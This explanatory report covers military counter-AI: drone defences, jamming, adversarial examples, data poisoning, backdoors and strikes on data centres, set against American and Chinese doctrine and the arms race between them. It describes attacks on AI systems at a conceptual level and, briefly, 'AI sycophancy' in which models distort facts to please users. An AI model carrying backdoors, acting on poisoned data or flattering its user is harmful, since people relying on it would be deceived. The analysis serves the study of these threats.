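# Military counter-AI capabilities and their effect on the arms race between the United States and China

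## What counter-AI means and how its effects can be judged

Counter-AI is any measure meant to make an enemy's artificial intelligence fail. Examples include shooting down a drone that steers itself, jamming the radio link it depends on, painting a vehicle so that image-recognition software misidentifies it, planting false records in the data from which a model learns, and bombing the data centre that runs the model. Much of counter-AI uses old methods, since armies have always tried to blind and fool one another, but fighting now depends more on unmanned machines and their software. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine.

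The United States and China are both putting AI into their forces, and each is also working out how to defeat the other's AI. This raises the questions of whether such defences can keep pace with the AI they target, and whether they ease or intensify the competition between the two countries.

People who disagree about counter-AI are often talking about different things, because the term is loose. Chinese military writers use "counter-AI warfare" for attacks on an opponent's data, algorithms and computing power, according to Defense One's November 2025 article *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*. In *SABER*, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, "counter-AI techniques" are the tools of a red team, which attacks its own side's systems to find weak points.

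### One drone, from camera to impact

*From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) traces how a small attack drone of a type Ukraine uses attacks a tank. A remote pilot flies the drone by radio and watches the picture from its camera. Once the pilot has the tank in view, software on the drone takes over and stores the patch of pixels that shows it. In a later frame, the software scores each candidate patch by how likely it is to show the same tank. Another module uses the scores to pick the tank's new position and steers towards it. This repeats until the drone hits or misses. To save computing, the drone scores only as many frames as it needs to keep track of the target.

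A defender can start by changing what the camera sees. Smoke hides a tank, a decoy imitates one, and camouflage makes the tank harder to find again. A subtler method is the adversarial example, an input altered so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. A printed pattern fixed to a vehicle can serve as one.

The radio link is the next weak point. Jamming drowns out a signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one, which can make a drone that relies on satellite navigation miscalculate its position. Both are forms of electronic warfare, the use of radio and other electromagnetic energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment. If the defender jams the control link before the pilot hands over to machine-vision guidance, the attack usually fails. This software follows a target in the camera image on its own, so that the drone no longer needs the link after the handover.

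Some attacks happen long before the drone flies. A model learns to distinguish tanks from tractors by training on a large set of labelled images, and an enemy can corrupt the model by corrupting those images, which is called data poisoning. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, describes a hypothetical system that learns to recognise enemy armoured vehicles, and pairs each stage of the system's life with a class of attack. The other classes are evasion (fooling the finished model with a misleading input), reverse engineering (working out how the model operates, or copying it) and inference (extracting facts about the data behind it). This kind of poisoning would probably have little effect on the drone's tracker, which only has to find the same patch again after a human has decided that the patch is a tank.

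Computing power matters little as a separate target on a small drone, because the defender can hardly reach the onboard chip without destroying the aircraft. It is an important target in larger systems, such as software that combines reports from hundreds of sensors and proposes targets to a headquarters. That software needs servers, electricity and network connections, which an enemy can bomb, hack or swamp with false signals. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, lists similar ways to attack military AI: stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), poisoning training data, blinding or spoofing sensors, disabling data relays and damaging hardware.

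Finally, the defender can destroy the drone in the air with a gun, a missile or an interceptor drone, which is a cheap unmanned aircraft built to destroy other drones. Military writers call this hard kill, and call disruption or deception soft kill. Hard kill works whatever software the drone carries, but the defender still has to spot the drone in time and hit it.

### Machines, software and programmes

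These measures serve three different aims. One is to defeat a machine that happens to carry AI. Most of what armies buy serves this aim, above all counter-drone systems (C-UAS in military texts), which detect, track, identify and stop unmanned aircraft.

Another aim is to defeat perception or decision software, wherever it runs, so that the enemy sees tanks that are not there or trusts a bad recommendation. The machine may be undamaged. A successful attack makes the software give a wrong answer, and the defender may never learn whether the attack worked.

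The most ambitious aim is to stop the enemy's AI programme itself. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the data centres that train and run military models to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. Besides bombing, possible attacks include cyber operations, interference with supply chains, and propaganda that stirs up local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects that supply them. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a Lieber Institute post, argues for secret American operations to corrupt an adversary's training data. Both are arguments about what states could or should do, and neither is evidence that such a campaign would work.

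Success at one of these aims is little evidence of success at the others. An army that shoots down nine in ten drones may still be unable to fool the targeting software in an enemy headquarters, and a strike on a data centre does not affect a drone already in the air with its model on board.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

A single drone can combine remote control, automation and autonomy. Under remote control, a person who is not on board actively operates the machine. Automated and autonomous machines both act with little or no human help. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing, uses "autonomy" only for systems that accomplish goals in complex and unpredictable surroundings. Automation covers narrower tasks, such as flying a set route or avoiding an obstacle.

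Under *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the US Department of Defense's governing directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The drone described above is therefore semi-autonomous, although it flies its last stretch alone, because a human picked the tank. A much cruder weapon with no machine learning would count as autonomous if it chose its own targets by a simple rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

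International forums have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) sees this as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Bondar and Mande want the new text to cover software that selects targets for other weapons, as well as the weapons themselves.

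Most counter-drone systems in service today face little AI. CSIS found that nearly every drone still needs a continuous link to an operator, and a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike takes three to six people for one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its onboard camera. A jammer that cuts this link, or a soldier who shoots at the drone with a rifle, is fighting a distant human pilot. Long-range Shahed-type drones, of which Russia launched about 5,300 in October 2025 alone, mostly fly to coordinates that their crews enter before launch. This is automation rather than AI, so the guns and missiles that bring them down are defeating a slow aircraft on a set course.

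Exceptions are becoming more common. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine, and Russia's V2U drone has come closest to full autonomy. Bondar and Mande write in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Either way, a high success rate against today's drones is weak evidence of how well countermeasures would work against drones that find and choose their own targets.

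Defences can be autonomous too, and American rules restrict them less than autonomous attack weapons. The Department of Defense normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if they target equipment and not people and an operator can step in. It also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include many jammers.

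### What keeping pace would mean

A defence keeps pace only if it passes three tests, and it can pass one while failing another.

**Does it work against the current threat?** The usual measure is the interception rate, the share of launched drones that the defender reports shot down or suppressed. But the harm to the defender depends on the number of leakers, the drones or missiles that get through. At a steady rate of 90 percent, an attack with 100 drones produces 10 leakers and an attack with 1,000 produces 100. The rate may also fall in larger attacks, because every defence can engage only so many targets at once. An attack that exceeds this limit saturates the defence, and the surplus gets through almost unopposed.

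The standard measure of whether a defender can afford to stop weapons at scale is the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender spends to stop one weapon divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. Suppose, with invented prices, that a defender fires two $100,000 interceptors to stop one $20,000 drone. The ratio is 200,000 / 20,000 = 10, and stopping 1,000 such drones costs the defender $200 million against the attacker's $20 million. This can still be worthwhile if the drone is heading for a radar worth far more than the interceptors, and a rich country can sustain a high ratio for a while. But the defender will run out of interceptors before it runs out of money if factories cannot replace them as fast as crews fire them.

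One test of a counter-AI capability is whether it adapts as fast as the attacker. Drone warfare changes so quickly that Grossman and Goldman expected their own account of it to be out of date by the time it appeared. Zachary Kallenborn and Marcel Plichta captured the pattern in the title of their paper "Drone, Counterdrone, Counter-Counterdrone", published in the Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026). Approval procedures can matter as much as engineering. In November 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a corrected copy of guidance meant to reform the Pentagon's lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Attackers face delays too. If an American autonomous weapon needs senior approval, a substantial change in its algorithms, or in the countermeasures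 it is expected to face, requires a new review, although officials can ask for a waiver in an emergency.

### What would count as calming or feeding the competition

An arms race is a build-up in which rivals arm in response to one another. Rising military budgets in two countries are not enough to prove a race, since each might be arming for its own reasons.

Counter-AI can create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. A country that surrounds its bases with excellent drone defences may only want to protect them, but its rival may think the country is preparing to attack without fear of retaliation.

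The offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, at equal cost. If a dollar's worth of drones forces the defender to spend ten dollars, the balance favours offence. In formal theory, whether better defences lead to more arming or less depends heavily on the assumptions.

In the meantime, observers can track each side's spending, how many drones, interceptors and jammers it fields, and how much it lets its machines decide. Spending is the easiest to track. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. A request is not money spent, but it does show intent. The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command is a sign of movement on autonomy. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up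 Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command in early December 2026. Any count of "autonomous" weapons, though, will depend on how that disputed word is defined.

Readiness to strike first is the most dangerous of the four and the hardest to observe. The Brookings experts define strategic stability as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force first. Counter-AI could weaken that stability if one side believed it could blind the other's software in the first hours of a war and would lose the chance by waiting. It could also strengthen stability if good defences convinced both sides that a surprise attack would fail.

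Competition intensifies when these measures rise because of the other side's defences, and it eases when they fall or level off for the same reason. The hardest part is showing that the defences caused the change. American drone spending has soared, but the war in Ukraine would probably have pushed it up even if China had never bought a jammer. The measures can also move in opposite directions. Two countries might spend heavily on defending their bases and, as a result, have less to gain from striking first.

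### Kinds of evidence

Official documents show what a military plans, or what it wants others to believe it plans, and a doctrine can describe a capability that nobody has built. Weapon tests use real equipment, but the organisers choose the targets and conditions, and the crews know that an attack is coming. Unlike tests, combat involves an enemy who is trying to win, but the figures usually come from one of the two armies. That army has reasons to exaggerate its success and often cannot tell whether a drone crashed because of jamming, bad weather or a faulty battery.

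Laboratory experiments on deceiving AI provide the most precise evidence, but their conditions are the least like a battlefield. In its description of the SABER program, DARPA acknowledges that researchers typically test such attacks with "relatively pristine control" over the conditions. It says that nobody has demonstrated the attacks in practice in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown.

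War games let people explore a conflict that has not happened, such as one over Taiwan, but the designers must decide beforehand how well each weapon works, which is often the point in dispute. Similarly, formal theory can show what follows from a set of assumptions but not that the assumptions hold. Historical rivalries have known outcomes, but there are few of them, and a radar operator's task in 1943 differed from a neural network's.

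The most direct evidence on the arms race is the budgets, purchases, deployments and exercises of the United States and China, but secrecy distorts it unevenly. American reporters can obtain an internal Pentagon memo within days, while comparable Chinese papers seldom reach the press, so the record tends to show American moves in more detail than Chinese ones.

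## What American and Chinese military documents say about defeating an enemy's AI

The fullest public account of how the PLA, China's armed forces, might defeat an enemy's AI is a May 2025 essay in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper. It ran in a series on "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war fought with AI and unmanned machines. Tye Graham and Peter W. Singer summarised it for American readers in Defense One that November. The essay is very probably an article on counter-AI operations by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie that *PLA Watch #5*, an Asia Society newsletter (Morris, Gao and Wei, 2025), dates to 20 May.

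### Data, algorithms and computing power

A military AI system needs data, algorithms to process the data and computers to run on. According to Graham and Singer, the Chinese writers recommended attacking all three at once as the most reliable way to "break intelligence".

Some attacks on data deceive the enemy's sensors. Coatings and emitters can give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another, and can imitate its engine vibration. Other attacks insert junk or corrupted examples into the enemy's data. Attacks on algorithms exploit weaknesses in the model itself. They use crafted inputs or disrupt its "reward" signals, the scores from which some AI systems learn which actions succeed. The system then wastes time on pointless searches.

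Attacks on computing power are either hard-kill or soft-kill. Hard kill usually means physical destruction, but here it includes cyberattacks as well as physical strikes on data centres and the links between them. Soft kill floods the area with electromagnetic noise, which uses up the enemy's scarce computing capacity and slows its decisions. PLA researchers writing in 2024 also counted data pollution as soft kill, along with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on cue.

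Combining the attacks makes sense if each defence covers only one of them. An army can retrain a model to ignore a misleading paint pattern, but retraining takes clean data and computing time, and the other attacks are meant to deprive the army of both.

Parts of the scheme are older than 2025. In a May 2020 essay on the risks of military AI, a contributor to PLA Daily (2020) noted that algorithms built on big data were still fragile when fed poisoned data. An April essay in PLA Daily (2021) used the example of Allied deception before the Normandy landings. The Allies sent two reconnaissance aircraft to the Calais area for every one they sent to Normandy, and kept the same ratio for targets bombed and tonnes of bombs dropped, so Germans who trusted the numbers would expect a landing at Calais. The writer predicted that this kind of data deception would spread from people to machines.

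A July 2021 essay in PLA Daily treated drone attack and the defence against it as a pair, and argued that the defender has a relatively wide choice of tools, since ordinary air defences can help too. It gave the example of the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Armenia used its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles against Azerbaijani drones. Armenia still lost, so having many kinds of tools is not enough.

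### How much weight the essays can bear

These essays are not orders or field manuals. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a January 2025 essay from PLA Daily, explains that the paper's editors review what they print for agreement with military and party positions. So Kang and Li's argument was at least acceptable to the leadership. But their article ran on page 7, which carried the paper's "Military Forum" essays in the 2020 and 2021 issues, and forum essays are not necessarily policy. Bassler and Noon (2021) warned in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* that such theorists' writings were "not authoritative". At that time the PLA had not adopted a definition of intelligentization.

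Books from military universities carry more weight. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) argues that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, from China's National Defence University, made intelligentized warfare the PLA's main picture of future conflict. The doctrine Mayer describes is mostly about using AI to decide faster than the enemy, but Chinese doctrine also covers disabling the enemy's systems. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the Pentagon thinks China's principal theory of war is probably "system destruction", which means paralysing an opponent by striking key nodes such as sensors, communications and command systems. Attacking an enemy's AI is an obvious extension of that theory, which is a better reason to take the May 2025 essay seriously than its publication in an official newspaper.

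American analysts disagree about what kind of article it was. Graham and Singer present it as a playbook for attack. Morris and colleagues describe it as a call to develop "anti-AI warfare", which suggests that the writers thought the PLA did not have enough of it yet. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, cite a 2025 work by two professors named Kang and Li at the PLA's Army Engineering University for the fear that an enemy will attack China's own computing centres or power plants. The names and the year suggest that this is the same article, in which case American analysts have also read it as an admission of weakness.

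### Decoys at Zhurihe

Exercises show what troops practise better than essays do. Graham and Singer describe an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. In Chinese exercises, Red normally represents China's own forces and Blue plays the enemy.

Blue began the exercise in darkness with a strike meant to wipe out Red's artillery, and the strike appeared to destroy some batteries. Blue began to move its guns, because an enemy can work out where shells came from and fire back. The controllers then stopped the exercise and revealed that Red had already destroyed more than half of Blue's firing units. Red's commander explained that he had scattered decoy guns over the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had mistaken these for real targets, and by firing at them Blue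 had shown Red where its guns were.

This is weak evidence about AI in particular. Dummy guns fooled artillery crews long before computers existed, and Graham and Singer do not say how much of the targeting Blue left to software. They also give no date or number of decoys. Controllers decided the losses, and the side standing in for the PLA won.

Chinese units also train to see through deception. In August 2023 an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets into its drills, so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 study described how an unmanned underwater vehicle could recognise and ignore acoustic decoys while attacking a ship. The PLA evidently expects an enemy to try to deceive its own machines in the same ways.

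Chinese firms already advertise equipment that would suit the scheme. JX Gauss offers full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Huaqin Technology markets camouflage that hides a vehicle's radar, infrared and visual signatures, and Chengdu M&S Electronics lists gear that generates false target signals. These advertisements don't show whether anyone has bought the equipment or what PLA units own.

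### What the PLA asks companies to build

Purchasing documents are firmer evidence than essays, because an organisation that publishes them is normally ready to spend money. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul did their study, has the largest public collection discussed here. It holds more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers used keyword searches and a language model to select these from a larger set, and used a model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked their analysis against the Chinese originals.

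Most of the requests about targeting concern finding, identifying and tracking things. Some relate directly to deception, including one for better "target recognition and de-camouflaging of camouflaged personnel". Others were for AI that removes background clutter from sensor returns or helps missiles tell a target from its surroundings. Many were for software that fuses data from different kinds of sensor, which matters for decoys because an inflatable gun that fools an ordinary camera may look wrong on radar or in infrared. To counter drones, the PLA wants data fusion that can make sense of many moving objects at once, such as a drone swarm.

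The PLA also wants tools for deceiving people and for detecting deception. One request described a system for making fake video and audio from a library of samples in at least ten languages. Another, for detecting such fakes, called for four detection models and three datasets for testing them. Taken together, the requests suggest that the PLA wants to improve its AI's perception, especially at sea and in space, where Probasco and colleagues find a particular emphasis on countering American strengths.

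The collection is a poor guide to how many decoys or jammers the PLA is buying. The researchers searched for AI, so a request for a thousand inflatable guns would probably not show up. They also largely left robotics and autonomous vehicles for later work, and they did not count requests by task because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The collection also omits classified purchases and major weapons systems. Most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for prototypes and experiments. Outsiders cannot easily check the findings, because the documents have since disappeared from the internet and the researchers withhold references to them.

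### Chinese doubts about Chinese AI

PLA authors write openly about weaknesses in their own AI, most of which an enemy could exploit. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with PLA ties. The shortage of real data is a recurring complaint. Sensors work badly under water, where few datasets exist, and there may be too few real examples of complex air combat to train on. Proposed remedies include collecting more data and filling the gaps with synthetic data. An enemy who behaves in ways the synthetic data doesn't cover would then have an advantage.

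Chinese authors also worry about deception. Zeng and Li wrote in 2024 that AI might "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it, since an enemy could feed Chinese systems fake signals, maps and videos. Others fear backdoors, and scholars at the PLA Army Research Institute have built a framework for assessing how vulnerable different PLA AI systems are. Systems may also fail without enemy interference, by inventing facts or by enclosing a commander in an "information cocoon" where they show only what fits the patterns they have found.

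Many of the proposed remedies concern people. Graham and Singer report that a PLA Daily article in April 2025 warned of commanders who depend too much on technology and amplify the biases in its training data. The article proposed adding deception to simulations and running war games in which officers practise spotting and overriding bad advice. In a later version of the idea, instructors can see when an officer overrides a wrong algorithm and have the officer explain why. Liu reports in the South China Morning Post article *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that PLA Daily warned in 2026 of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to alter facts to suit a user's biases.

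I do not think the training idea fits easily with the PLA's reason for wanting decision software. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA sees such software as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. The PLA uses the term "five incapables" for areas in which officers often struggle, including judging a situation independently and managing the unexpected. Those same officers must now notice when the software is wrong, while an enemy tries to make the errors look plausible. Graham and Singer cite no results showing how often trainees succeed.

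A CSET study of 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 described the obstacles that Chinese defence experts saw in their own military AI. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed about 370 theory articles that PLA Daily printed in 2023 and found writers who worried about unreliable data, malfunctions, unintended escalation and enemy manipulation.

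American and Japanese analysts disagree about how much attention PLA writers pay to escalation. Wang and colleagues found little discussion of it in the PLA literature and suggest that it may be a blind spot. Takagi, a Japanese colonel, lists it among the risks that PLA writers acknowledge. According to the 2020 PLA Daily essay, AI leaves an opponent less time to react, which increases the temptation to strike first and weakens strategic stability. The disagreement may come from the sources, since Wang and colleagues relied mainly on academic journals and Takagi on newspaper essays. Wang and colleagues caution that journals may not reflect what PLA units do.

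### American doctrine and the argument for "analytic superiority"

Much of the official American writing is about stopping drones. The Pentagon adopted a strategy for countering unmanned systems in December 2024, the Army has counter-drone manuals, and Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (JIATF-401) coordinates and buys the equipment.

Grossman and Goldman wrote about this in a September 2026 article for *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal. Goldman is a cyber strategist at the National Security Agency, and Grossman directs a data science centre at the University of Chicago. They argue that armed forces should pursue "analytic superiority" instead of racing to deploy AI. They mean the advantage gained by collecting data, building models and using them in military systems while degrading an enemy's ability to do the same.

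The "analytic diamond" framework has four corners: computing infrastructure, models, operations (getting a model into real use) and a strategy that sets priorities among the other three. An enemy can attack any step in building and using AI. If two armies both use AI to write intelligence assessments, one can get ahead by adding a new type of data and working faster. The other can poison the data its rival relies on, or plant exploits in its rival's computers in peacetime and activate them in wartime.

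This is close to the Chinese scheme, which also covers data, models and computing power. Grossman and Goldman add operations, where a model can fail because of poor integration or untrained users. In the Chinese writings, that problem comes up mainly as a worry about the PLA's own officers, but an attacker could also exploit it. An enemy that loses confidence in its software may stop using it, even if the software still works.

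Grossman and Goldman apply the framework to the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in a memorandum on 9 January 2026. They credit Hegseth with covering infrastructure and model development and with stressing experiments, but object that the memorandum has no analytic strategy and no framework for moving models from experiments into operations. In their view, it treats the problem as a race to own the most powerful model, when a "good enough" model in the right system is worth more than a better one in a laboratory. As evidence, they point out that smaller, specialised models found some of the same software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026. They also cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built a roughly competitive model in 2025 at much lower cost than American firms.

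Their article ends with a thought experiment. One side uses the latest frontier models for command and logistics in a distant war. The other puts small models on mobile phones, links nearby phones together and tries to gain an overwhelming advantage in the first 24 hours. They leave open who would win.

I find the case for good-enough models fairly convincing for tasks like steering a drone, where the model has to run on a small chip. It is weaker for finding software vulnerabilities, because a model that finds "some of the same" vulnerabilities as a stronger one may miss the others. The claim that the United States lacks a strategy for degrading enemy AI is harder to judge, because a plan to corrupt Chinese data or plant exploits in Chinese servers would be secret and unlikely to appear in a public memorandum.

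Most of the American programmes that Graham and Singer list protect or test America's own models, such as DARPA's work on resisting adversarial examples. They want the Pentagon to build on these programmes and change its training. Units that play the enemy would get AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits, and every major exercise would include real and fake targets. This amounts to adopting a Chinese training practice. CSET recommends spending on deception and on measures against China's increasingly capable surveillance ("counter sensing"), and preparing to counter Chinese decision software.

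These American texts have no more authority than the Chinese ones, and neither Goldman's article nor Kang and Li's states official policy. But *Joint Force Quarterly* printed an attack on the defence secretary's strategy, and PLA Daily would be very unlikely to print a similar attack on the Chinese leadership. An essay in PLA Daily is therefore better evidence of what the leadership will tolerate, while the American article is better evidence of a real disagreement.

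### How each side writes about the other

Writers in both countries justify counter-AI by pointing to the rival. Graham and Singer warn that the US military is falling behind in a growing "deception gap". CSET presents its advice on counter-sensing as a response to Chinese purchasing. Morris and colleagues report that the May 2025 Chinese case for anti-AI warfare was based on expecting adversaries such as the United States to rely heavily on AI. Liu reports in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* that PLA Daily also used the 2026 American and Israeli campaign against Iran to urge faster adoption of AI.

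Some Chinese authors describe the result as a race. The 2020 PLA Daily essayist called it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. The essayist argued that no great power dares to fall behind, even when the technology is unreliable. Pei and Shi (2026), of the National Defence University, predicted an escalating contest between drones, the "spear", and counter-drone AI, the "shield". They expected large numbers of cheap drones to overwhelm expensive defences, and defenders to respond with lasers, microwaves and drones of their own.

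Both are opinions, and neither shows that a particular Chinese programme was a response to an American one. But they show how documents alone could intensify an arms race. If American planners follow Graham and Singer's advice, they will be responding partly to a newspaper essay, and PLA units may have done much less than it proposed.

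## Counter-drone systems in service and how they perform in tests

Most of the counter-AI equipment that armies own in quantity is for stopping drones. In American trials, it seems to find drones better than it disables them. In 2024 U.S. Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, held its first Falcon Peak trial in Colorado. Afterwards its commander, General Gregory Guillot, called the military "pretty good" at detecting drones and "okay, not great" at tracking them. Breaking Defense's *With daily drone incursions over bases, NORTHCOM takes aim through Falcon Peak* (2025) reports that he rated the military's ability to defeat them as "poor", especially with only jamming and other non-kinetic means.

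The Pentagon sorts drones by size. Group 1 covers drones up to about 9 kilograms, and Group 2 covers those up to about 25 kilograms. Group 3, which includes the Shahed, covers drones up to about 600 kilograms.

### Finding the drone

Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. It works at night, in most weather, and whether or not the drone is transmitting. But a small drone reflects about as much energy as a bird, and trees or buildings can hide one that flies low.

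Radio detectors pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot. They are cheap, they don't give away the defender's position, and some can locate the pilot. They cannot detect a drone that transmits nothing, either because it flies itself or because the pilot steers it through a fibre-optic cable. Breaking Defense attributes the growing popularity of acoustic sensors to such drones. The Norwegian firm Squarehead showed an acoustic sensor at Falcon Peak in 2025 that picks up sound from all directions and filters out sounds unlike a drone's. Wind and traffic noise shorten the range of acoustic sensors.

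Cameras can confirm what the other sensors have found, but fog and rain block their view. The American company Thalrix sells a camera, which costs about $20,000, or $30,000 with night vision, that can spot a Group 1 drone about 1.5 kilometres away. If a drone approached from that distance at 30 metres per second, the crew would have 50 seconds to identify and stop it.

Combining these sensors requires software that many bases lack. In *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026), Cory Siskind, whose company Base Operations sells such software to the Air Force, says that many systems cover only a small area. She describes officers who typed each sighting into a spreadsheet and turned the list into a daily briefing slide. She has a commercial interest in saying so, but the Pentagon found a similar gap in its own exercises.

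### Jammers, guns and interceptor drones

Counter-drone methods differ most in how many drones they can handle and whether they work on a drone without a radio link.

| Method | Magazine | Drones at once | Drone with no radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and spoofing | Lasts as long as the power | Many, if they use the affected frequencies | Useless against the controls; may still upset satellite navigation |
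| Guns | Many rounds, short range | One per gun | Works |
| Missiles | A few per launcher | One per missile | Works |
| Interceptor drones | A few per launcher or kit | One per interceptor | Works |
| Lasers | Lasts as long as the power and cooling | One per beam | Works |
| High-power microwaves | Lasts as long as the power and cooling | Several, if they are close together | Works, unless shielding protects the electronics |

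When a jammer cuts the control link, most commercial drones hover, land or fly home. Other devices imitate the pilot's signal and take control of the drone. Either method costs little more than the electricity it uses. But jamming can disrupt aircraft guidance and mobile phones, so bases in the United States can rarely use it freely. Drones that hop between frequencies or carry directional antennas are harder to jam.

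Guns are cheap to fire but have a short range, and stray rounds and falling debris can hurt people below. A shotgun brought down a drone during the September 2026 Falcon Peak trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona (photograph in Vincent, 2026, *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*). The Air Force's research laboratory has also mounted a shotgun on a drone.

Missiles reach further and cost far more. Michael Dodd, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for critical technologies, called shooting down $1,000 drones with multi-million-dollar systems "completely unsustainable", according to DefenseScoop's *After Army commits to Joint Laser Weapon System program by 2028* (2026). At $2 million, the figure another official used, a missile would cost 2,000 times as much as the drone.

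The Congressional Research Service (2025) lists three main Army systems that use guns, missiles or interceptors. M-SHORAD is a Stryker armoured vehicle with Stinger missiles, a 30-millimetre cannon and a machine gun. IFPC, the Indirect Fire Protection Capability, is a ground-based missile launcher. LIDS combines radars, 30-millimetre cannons and the Coyote, a small expendable interceptor. Coyote has the clearest combat record of any American interceptor, with 170 kills reported in The War Zone's *Army Coyote Drone Hunting Drones Have Scored 170 Combat Kills*.

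Newer interceptors are smaller and cheaper. Anduril's Anvil, which rams its target, is part of a "flyaway kit" that Northern Command can send to a base within 24 hours. The kit costs up to $12 million and has a radar and camera tower, an infrared sensor, a jammer and about six Anvils. Without reloading, the Anvils can ram about six drones, or a few more if some survive. An Anvil that brought down a target in 2025 had already flown in an earlier event.

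JIATF-401, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, has also given Perennial Autonomy a three-year contract worth up to $500 million for the Merops interceptor and the Bumblebee quadcopter. The Pentagon announced that American forces in the Middle East were already using the company's drones. But Janes reported in July 2026 that the task force had evaluated the Bumblebee V2 for nine weeks and was still deciding whether to take it to the next stage before production. These interceptors find their targets partly by computer vision, so an enemy could try to deceive them in the same ways it would an attack drone.

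### Lasers and microwaves

A laser either heats one spot on a drone until something burns through or fails, or dazzles its camera. It has to stay on each target for seconds at a time, so it handles drones one by one. If it needs five seconds to disable a drone and two more to aim at the next, it could stop seven in the 50 seconds between detection at 1.5 kilometres and impact, and a group of ten would overwhelm it. Fog, rain and dust weaken the beam. A beam that misses keeps going, and Northern Command's deputy test director, Jason Mayes, worried that one might disrupt a satellite.

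The Army now uses lasers against real drones. On the nights of 25 and 26 August 2026, soldiers at the Mexican border brought down three drones with a laser called AMP-HEL, according to DVIDS's *Joint Task Force* (2026), an official release that links the drones to cartels. Conditions were close to ideal for a laser, since these were surveillance drones flying in small numbers over desert. Soon afterwards the Army ordered dozens of LOCUST X3 lasers from AeroVironment for $464.8 million, in what the company described as the first American production contract for a directed-energy weapon. The Navy is further behind. In a 2024 trial, the destroyer USS Preble used its laser against a single drone, according to EX2's *US Navy demonstrates High Energy Laser in DOT&E trial*.

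A high-power microwave weapon emits a burst of radio energy that induces currents in a drone's circuits, disrupting or burning out the electronics. Its wide beam can hit several drones at once, and it affects the flight computer as well as the radio, so autonomous drones are also vulnerable. Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* reports that some analysts expect more from microwaves than from lasers for this reason. The energy reaching the drone falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power. The beam can also damage friendly electronics in its path.

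Microwave weapons have performed well against groups of drones in published trials. Epirus, the American maker of the Leonidas weapon, reported that it stopped all 61 drones in an August 2025 demonstration in Indiana, including 49 with one pulse. The British defence ministry reported that a similar truck-mounted weapon had defeated more than 100 drones over a series of trials, including two swarms in one engagement. It put the weapon's range at up to a kilometre and its cost at about 10 pence a shot. Both results come from organisations that built or paid for the weapon they were reporting on. The 49 quadcopters were also flying together, which made them an ideal target for a wide beam, and an attacker who knew about Leonidas would spread them out.

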